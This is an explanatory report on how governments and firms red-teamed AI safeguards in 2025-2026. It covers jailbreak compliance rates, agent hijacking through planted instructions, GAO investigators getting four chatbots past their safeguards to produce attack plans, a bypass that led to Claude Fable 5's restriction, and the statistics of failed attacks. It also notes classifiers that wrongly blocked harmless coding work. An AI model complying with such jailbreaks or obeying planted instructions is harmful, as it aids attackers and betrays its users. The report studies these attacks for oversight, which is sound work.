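CAISI published its first large assessment of this kind, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, in September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

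The capability gap was smaller, with the best American model solving over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Lutnick cited the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. A jailbreak test cannot support a claim that broad, since a hospital that uses DeepSeek to summarise documents has no reason to care whether a criminal can jailbreak a separate copy. The finding about planted instructions is more relevant to ordinary customers.

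Some later assessments did not cover safeguards. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, it tested the model's abilities in cyber, software, science and mathematics. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

### GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most detailed public government measurements of safeguards. Z.ai, another Beijing company, released the model on 16 June 2026. The assessment is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished the published version on 17 July or later, some weeks after the administration halted CAISI's reports in June.

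CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive cyber work, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and reported the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker would often have got less help by using it than by asking directly.

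By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it the work without the malicious framing. In ten tasks, the model had to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, over a conversation of up to 300 turns. Its safeguards seem to respond to stated bad intentions, which an attacker can leave out. If CAISI had used only the 30 blunt requests, it would have reported that the model was fairly robust.

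The biology results were worse for Z.ai. Its GLM-5.2 model answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models did, and with more relevant detail, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test, which included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not accuracy, so some detailed answers may have been wrong.

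CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of planting the instructions.

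Z.ai had published no safeguard results for comparison. Even a perfect score would have meant less for GLM-5.2 than for a model available only through its developer's servers, because people who run their own copy can edit the weights to remove its refusals. For this reason, CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### GLM-5.2's capabilities

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber work, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

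Part of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. Each model gets 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can from each. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

To combine several tests into one number, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

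pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about 91% of the time. This lets CAISI compare models that have not all taken the same tests. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. A model that writes excellent exploits but navigates large networks poorly would get a middling score that describes neither skill well.

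### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, which went on sale on 16 July 2026. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights.

The evaluation of Kimi K3 mainly tested its capabilities. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

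The testers also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. The network has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the result mostly applies to small, poorly protected organisations, and only after someone has given the model access to the network.

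The testers found, as a by-product, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. They did not need a jailbreak, and they did not measure how the model handled biology or openly malicious requests. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so any safeguard it adds now will not reach copies people have already downloaded.

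Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the model is on NIST's list of CAISI's assessments and announcements. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news story, reports that the institute found GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's. This finding concerns the model's capability. If GLM-5.3 also doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, it would score higher than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though the Japanese testers may have used different tasks.

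These results also affect how serious a jailbreak of an American model is. On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak would now score low on capability gain if it got the model to write exploits no better than Kimi K3's. It would score high if it let the model achieve arbitrary code execution against half of the flaws in ExploitBench.

### Are the comparisons fair?

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added classifiers and did not test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek sell. CAISI acknowledges that tests of those services might give different results, especially on safeguards and security.

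Testing the weights alone is reasonable if the concern is a criminal who downloads them, because that person gets exactly what CAISI tested. The results are a poor guide to Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own products, which may have filters. Headlines about "Chinese safeguards" often omit this distinction. The comparison also partly measures the difference between open and closed models. An American open-weight model running without classifiers would be a useful control.

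In the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' classifiers but left every model's trained refusals in place, so a model that refused some of the tasks would score below its actual ability. Refusals probably did not lower GLM-5.2's exploit-writing score much, since it refused none of the ten exploit tasks in the safeguard test.

A limit on computing can also lower a model's score. Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and each attempt at the simulated network stopped at 100 million of them. A model that works well but slowly would lose points. UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably slightly underestimates the best that open-weight models can do. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain because Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the two bodies could run, so they had to estimate the score from ExploitBench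 alone.

Small differences in scores are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, presumably because the test set-up had changed. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is much too large for such a change to explain.

Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability higher than CAISI did, placing it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model has to rewrite software in another programming language. Developers cannot train on an unpublished test, which is a good reason to trust CAISI's figure over Z.ai's. But outsiders cannot check the test for mistakes, and CAISI's duty to promote American AI gives Chinese companies a reason to doubt the result.

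CAISI took steps to avoid understating GLM-5.2's performance. It used the settings Z.ai recommends, reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the model was running properly, and adopted a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores. UK AISI has also run its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with separate tasks for individual skills and for long attacks on simulated networks. The numbers in CAISI's assessments are probably about right for the versions it tested, but they are not enough to support the political claims that officials base on them.

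### The GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to study how people could misuse commercial AI. Investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms, and GAO did not ask the developers for access. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 16 October, and the agency published it on 18 November.

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified the platforms in the results only as A to D. Investigators ran the experiment once on each platform, in April 2026, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

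All four platforms produced a plan with specific targets in under 12 hours. In every case the investigators set off the safeguards, which GAO describes as refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but got past them with techniques already in common use. GAO withheld the sensitive details.

Investigators worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans they could safely check, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. Nobody carried out the plans. ABC News reported that one of the experts was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. These checks provide stronger evidence than having another AI model grade the answers. But "viable" is a yes-or-no judgment, and GAO's summary mentions no comparison group working without a chatbot.

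GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says in its web summary that the chatbots combined existing information into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If that is right, they mainly save an attacker time. This could still be dangerous, because someone who spends months planning an attack has more chances to make mistakes, attract attention or give up.

GAO interviewed officials from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and printed the companies' written comments. The companies said they test their systems continually and use several layers of protection, and all four said they had improved their models or safeguards since the spring. GAO ran each experiment only once, before those changes, so its results cannot confirm the improvements. Readers also cannot tell which company had the most to fix.

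Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of her first hearings on the risks of AI (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Associated Press).

### Can safeguards be strong if GAO got past all of them?

A model could quite possibly help a tester plan a bombing within an afternoon yet resist weeks of expert work on a pathogen, because developers do not protect every subject equally. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its much wider safety margin for Fable 5 concerns cyberattacks. Homemade bombs and shootings at substations kill far fewer people than a pandemic could, and much of the information about them is in libraries and on the internet. Blocking every question about fertiliser, drones or the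 power grid would also frustrate many farmers and engineers.

GAO's target was easier than UK AISI's usual one, because its investigators needed only one plan for one scenario rather than a universal jailbreak. Four successes in four runs also don't prove a high success rate. If each run had only a 50% chance of working, all four would still succeed one time in 16. Even a 50% chance would be useful to a real attacker, though, who could try again after a failure.

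The covert method has an advantage over the more technical tests because privileged access cannot explain the investigators' success. GAO's investigators used the same products as everyone else, saw no classifier scores or design documents, and were subject to whatever account monitoring the companies had running. A developer that wants to dismiss the result has to argue that the plans were not much use, or that in a real case it would have spotted the user and called the police in time. GAO's study does not settle either point.

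### The tests side by side

| Tester and system | Access and effort | Safeguard or security finding | Repair | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | Attack on the agent's user worked about half the time | Within one business day, according to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| UK AISI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Prototypes and models that did not refuse | Over a dozen reports of weaknesses in biological safeguards | Fixes for some | OpenAI |
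| CAISI and UK AISI: Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Prototypes, unprotected models, live scores; hours not given | Several universal jailbreaks | Patches and a redesign; work on one continuing | Anthropic |
| CAISI: DeepSeek R1-0528, 2025 | Downloaded weights; a common jailbreak | Complied with 94% of malicious requests | None reported | CAISI |
| UK AISI: GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, 2026 | Not given by Transformer | Multiple vulnerabilities | Not given by Transformer | OpenAI and Anthropic |
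| CAISI: GLM-5.2, 2026 | Downloaded weights; 30 blunt cyber requests, 30 public jailbreaks, 10 exploit tasks | Refused most blunt requests but no exploit tasks | None reported | CAISI |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3, 2026 | Before release of the weights; 41 exploit tasks, 10 network attacks | Safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work | None reported | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GAO: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, 2026 | Public products, covertly; one run each, under 12 hours | Attack plans from all four | Improvements reported by the companies | GAO |

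## What happened when CAISI tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted the model after learning of a way round its safeguards. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Anthropic announced the same day that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Other testers had attacked the safeguards before the release, and more is publicly known about what they found.

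### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to a few vetted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing.

Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models indicate how much cyber capability the safeguards have to restrict. In one test, a model receives known crashes in the Firefox browser and tries to turn them into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's most capable model for general use, succeeded in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller when the models had to find flaws themselves. Given widely used open-source programs and no hints about where to look, Mythos 5 crashed 80.0%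 of its targets and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%. UK AISI, which tested early versions of Mythos 5, judged that it could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them.

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe that monitors the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. That model decides whether to block the conversation, based on its content and the probe's result. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place on most interfaces, so an attacker gets a weaker model's answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happens in under 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic for 30 days so its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

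### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic wrote a set of offensive cyber tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware, that its older models could usually complete. If testers couldn't get the model to complete one, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

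UK AISI made progress sooner than that. It received the launch version of the cyber safeguards and chose its own tests. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task in which the model used tools by itself. The jailbreak could not reliably get the model to finish a long task, and UK AISI was still working on that when Fable 5 went on sale.

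UK AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a shortened testing period. Its team also had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the hours it took are not a fair way to compare Fable 5 with other models. This is still the most useful account in the card, because UK AISI wrote it and gave the approximate time and the extent of the success.

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a bug bounty with Anthropic that paid people for successful jailbreaks. By 5 June the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. Contestants found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. If Anthropic's estimate is right, the average attempt took about 36 seconds, so many of them were probably quick tries or small variations.

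The public contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Anthropic left this out when it cited "over 1,000 hours of testing" in its launch announcement. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that this contest was short and that contestants could not run highly automated attacks.

Several firms tested mostly on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a Firefox flaw, using an approach it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt to the launch version. It also spent about five days using a published jailbreaking technique, which produced some answers to single requests but no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. ALICE, a third firm, could not get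 the model to complete any of its tasks, though it found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns to complete each task. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were a large improvement, since the attacker was the same in each case. But the tasks were short and fairly simple, and Anthropic had used its own automated attackers to help train the classifiers.

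Almost all of this evidence reached the public through Anthropic. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card's transparency with that of earlier Anthropic cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not evaluate the models. (CAISS is a research centre at Simula in Norway and has no connection with CAISI.)

### Was CAISI among the early testers?

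Anthropic does not name CAISI in the part of the card about attacks on the cyber safeguards. But three days after the launch, it said that the US government had helped to red-team these safeguards in the preceding weeks. It said that the government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent a combined "thousands of hours" on the work, but did not say how many of those hours were the government's.

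The card describes one outside partner without naming it. The partner tested the final launch version with single requests for help planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the partner found its safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested. A few weeks later, CAISI also used 30 public jailbreaks on openly malicious cyber requests in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The partner may therefore have been CAISI, though another tester could easily have chosen the same number.

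If CAISI ran the test, the perfect score should be read with caution, because blunt requests made GLM-5.2 look safer than it was. A test of single harmful requests would probably also have missed the bypass that got Fable 5 restricted, because Anthropic considers the work that bypass unlocked routine and defensive.

### Off the market for nineteen days

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control directive that cited national security and barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed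 available.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government then to give Mythos 5 to more of its partners in the US and abroad.

Mythos 5, the less guarded product, therefore came back first, though only for organisations that the government had approved. That sequence makes sense for an export control, which governs who receives a technology. It is less clear why a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to a ban on Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. Officials may have wanted to keep the underlying model from foreigners by any route, or they may have written a broad order in a hurry.

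### Two accounts of the bypass

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and issued the directive.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, and officials had so far presented only verbal evidence. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

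Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in this first statement, although it had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It may have seen a different version of the report, or thought the code too trivial to mention. It disclosed the code on 30 June, along with a comparison meant to show that the code was harmless. Anthropic had tested whether eight less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. All eight could, and several could also find the flaws.

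This is persuasive evidence that nothing in Amazon's report was dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because a real attacker would not choose software whose flaws were minor and already known. Officials would have wanted to know what happened when somebody used the technique on a harder target, where Haiku 4.5 would fail and Fable 5 might not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its most powerful models, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

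The capability tests make the bypass somewhat less worrying. Mythos 5 is moderately better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws and about ten times as likely to turn a Firefox crash into a working exploit. A bypass that unlocked only flaw-finding would therefore give an attacker a modest advantage over using Opus 4.8, while one that unlocked exploitation would give a large advantage. Amazon's single demonstration, which any small model could write, does not show which kind of bypass it had found.

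Officials said Anthropic had not taken their request for repairs seriously enough. Their complaint is compatible with Anthropic's account, since a company that considers a finding trivial is unlikely to treat the repair as urgent. If the request concerned the product on sale, Anthropic had at most three days to respond before the order arrived. Judging who was being unreasonable would require knowing when officials first asked, what evidence they gave and what Anthropic answered.

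Some outsiders interested in AI security thought the order was excessive. Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about attacks on language models, linked to Anthropic's statement the next day and commented, "Well this is nuts". However, he was reacting to an unprecedented order, before Anthropic had published any technical comparison.

The system card gives a better reason to doubt that the bypass alone explains the restriction. It disclosed at launch that UK AISI had needed only a few hours to get answers about exploitation, and had then reached several steps of an attack. On paper, that is a broader failure than the one Anthropic describes in Amazon's report, but it did not lead to an order by itself. Amazon's technique may have been easier for an ordinary user to repeat, which would be a good reason to treat it as more urgent. Or officials may have acted on Amazon's report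 because it was the one they received.

### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies to that technique, which had prompted the export controls, and not to jailbreaks in general. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported it correctly when the model returned.

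Anthropic does not say how many attempts the figure is based on, who made them, or whether they included variations on the technique. If the testers only replayed the original attack, the figure is weak evidence that the repair would stop a new one.

Even if the new classifier caught every request that used the technique, it would have changed little about the original findings. Caught requests go to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that Anthropic showed could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit code. Opus 4.8 might refuse, but its safeguards are much easier to get past than Fable 5's. The classifier is useful mainly because it stops people from using the technique on problems that only Fable 5 can solve, although Anthropic maintains that the technique would not work on those problems anyway.

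The new classifier flagged programmers' harmless requests more often. Anthropic published a figure for the benefit of the repair but not for this increase. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that some users complained in July that the returned model had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm then found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

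The clearest figure comes from the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with different safeguards. paddo points to a table in which Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. That is a substantial loss for legitimate users, though the July classifier may have affected them more or less.

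### "Extraordinarily strong"

Anthropic mentions CAISI's tests in one sentence of its 30 June announcement. It writes there that the centre's researchers tried out its "prior" safeguards as well as the new ones, and that they shared its view of both as extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's paraphrase of a government finding, published on a day when the company needed to reassure customers. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the finding, because CAISI's parent department had just shown that it could take the product off the market. But the company could still have left out qualifications that came with it.

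A reader would need to know several things to assess the opinion:

- The version. "Prior safeguards" could mean those that Fable 5 launched with or a version from before the launch. CAISI may have tested them on Fable 5 or, like most of the private firms, on Opus 4.8. The announcement deals with cyber safeguards, so the opinion probably does not extend to biology.
- The attack budget. Anthropic does not say how many people took part, how long they had, or whether they could use the unguarded model and live classifier scores.
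- The test requests. CAISI may have used long, realistic tasks or single, openly malicious questions, and may or may not have tried new variations on Amazon's technique.
- The pass mark. "Extraordinarily strong" could mean stronger than other companies' safeguards, or strong enough to stop a particular kind of attacker. CAISI could hold the first opinion without the second.
- The findings. UK AISI found a jailbreak in the launch safeguards within hours. CAISI may have reproduced it, found others or found none.
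- Dissent. Anthropic attributes the opinion to CAISI's researchers, which could mean the whole team or the people it dealt with. It does not say whether CAISI's leadership or the Commerce Department adopted it as a formal finding.

UK AISI answers more of these questions in its few paragraphs in the system card than Anthropic does in its sentence about CAISI, although UK AISI had not finished its work when it wrote those paragraphs.

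The phrase is believable as a comparison with other models. The unnamed partner reached a similar conclusion, and Anthropic's automated attacker did far worse against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8. The phrase is much less convincing as a claim that the safeguards would defeat a skilled and patient team, given what UK AISI achieved in about two days. Readers deciding whether Fable 5 was safe to have on the market probably took it in the second sense.

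### Why restrict a model whose safeguards were already strong?

The praise applies equally to the old and new safeguards, so it does not show that the repair improved them. It is also hard to reconcile with the restriction. If the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, officials in the same department had taken the product away from all its users over a weakness that their own specialists did not consider serious or did not yet know about.

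Several explanations could reconcile the two positions. CAISI may not have tested the old safeguards until after 12 June, in which case officials acted without its opinion. Officials may also have held Fable 5 to a higher standard than other products because its underlying model was so powerful, and considered even a narrow bypass of strong safeguards unacceptable. Or they may have cared less about the safeguards than about the company's attitude and foreigners' access to the model.

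The last explanation fits the public evidence best. Officials complained about Anthropic's response to their request, and they applied the order to Mythos 5, where the bypass was irrelevant. It would also explain why the government lifted the controls after less than three weeks, once Anthropic had built a classifier with government help and promised to cooperate more closely. This is an inference from limited evidence, much of it from Anthropic.

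The date of CAISI's first test would help settle the matter. If CAISI tested the safeguards before the launch and thought well of them, the department either overruled its own experts or did not consult them. If CAISI first tested the old safeguards during the restriction, its favourable opinion may have helped end the restriction.

### Fable 5.1

On 30 June, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It also promised to lend them technical staff and computing power for their tests, and to share any new safeguard built in response to a significant jailbreak so they could test it independently. The next release in the series was Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

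Anthropic had meanwhile changed what its safeguards allow. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that all users may now ask the model to look for flaws in source code. The safeguards still block the same work on compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often do not.

Less than three months after the restriction, Anthropic allowed everyone to do much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass for, and with a more capable model. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts on the Firefox test. The change supports Anthropic's claim that the June findings were mostly harmless. It also means that the classifier built to satisfy the government enforced a limit that Anthropic soon loosened. It is less clear whether the new policy would allow the exploit code from June. The policy lets the model write inputs that demonstrate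 a flaw, but not working exploits, and Amazon's example could be either. If officials accepted the new policy, their worry in June can hardly have been that the model could find flaws in source code.

Three outside companies attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests but never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. After reviewing them, Anthropic concluded that one was permitted behaviour and six others had produced no exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got an exploit, but a less capable second model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but the testing did not establish this.

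10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. In tests with Anthropic's own automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Those tests used a revised set of tasks, so their results can't be reliably compared with the 5% from June.

Anthropic names no government body among the testers of these safeguards, though CAISI may have tested them privately, as it apparently did in June. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called it the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation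 of an Anthropic model. The British government replied that UK AISI was still working closely with the company. UK AISI had made more progress against Fable 5 than any other tester, but it seems to have had no chance to try its methods on Fable 5.1 before the model's public release.

Anthropic's headline claim also became weaker. In June the company reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September, using its new severity scale, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1 or Fable 5. In Anthropic's example, a critical jailbreak must be universal, easy to find and easy to use, so a universal jailbreak that experts spent a month developing and kept secret might not qualify. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but the new wording leaves open whether UK AISI or anyone else completed one for Fable 5 after June.

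### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement as before: one model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version, Fable, and a verification programme for organisations that want Mythos. UK AISI was involved again, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new system card, lists its testing under alignment, which covers whether the model itself behaves badly. Alignment testing is separate from attacking the safeguards against misuse, so this does not show that UK AISI made another attempt at the jailbreak it was still developing in June.

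## What does it prove when testers fail to break a safeguard?

Testers who fail to break a safeguard have not proved that no universal jailbreak exists, because the next attacker may try something new. Their failed attacks only put a limit on how easy one could be to find. A single universal jailbreak is enough to refute the claim that none exists, however many other attacks fail, but testers have to show that it works on tasks it wasn't built for and on the version the claim is about.

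The same asymmetry exists throughout computer security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe a system failing but can never observe that it is secure. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which might mean that the password was good enough or that nobody had tried to guess it. He adds that no observation can show that a defence was unnecessary, so defences accumulate. When Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, no red-team result could have proved that the old restriction was unnecessary, so the company had to judge who benefits most from that kind of help.

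AI developers do not always claim that no jailbreak exists. Anthropic wrote in June that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. It claimed that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that its classifiers made successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". The first claim is more reassuring the harder people have looked for a universal jailbreak. A single jailbreak would refute the second claim only if somebody had found it without much expense or effort.

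### Three hundred failures

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. Surgeons have a similar problem when they report a series of operations without a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a formula often called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n independent cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

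The formula comes from asking how high the success rate could be before a run of failures became surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 attempts the limit is 1%, so the result is compatible with an attack that works once in a hundred tries. (This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. It means that if the rate were higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.)

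A 1% success rate would be enough for an attacker whose software sends thousands of requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many failed attempts it takes to rule out lower rates. The last column of the table adds what each rate would mean for an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Failures needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
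|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1% |

Kaur nevertheless argues that a clean result, in which testers get no harmful answers, can be good evidence when such answers would otherwise be fairly common. For example, testers might send 520 requests to learn whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much information as getting exactly one harmful answer. If it is 0.1%, one harmful answer provides 1.7 times as much information as a clean result, and at 0.001%, about 266 times as much. Red-teaming can therefore support claims about everyday misuse much better than claims about rare and catastrophic misuse.

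How much evidence is enough also depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. To choose between the same two hypotheses, this regulator would need 915 clean attempts if the higher rate was 1%, and 92,097 if it was 0.01%.

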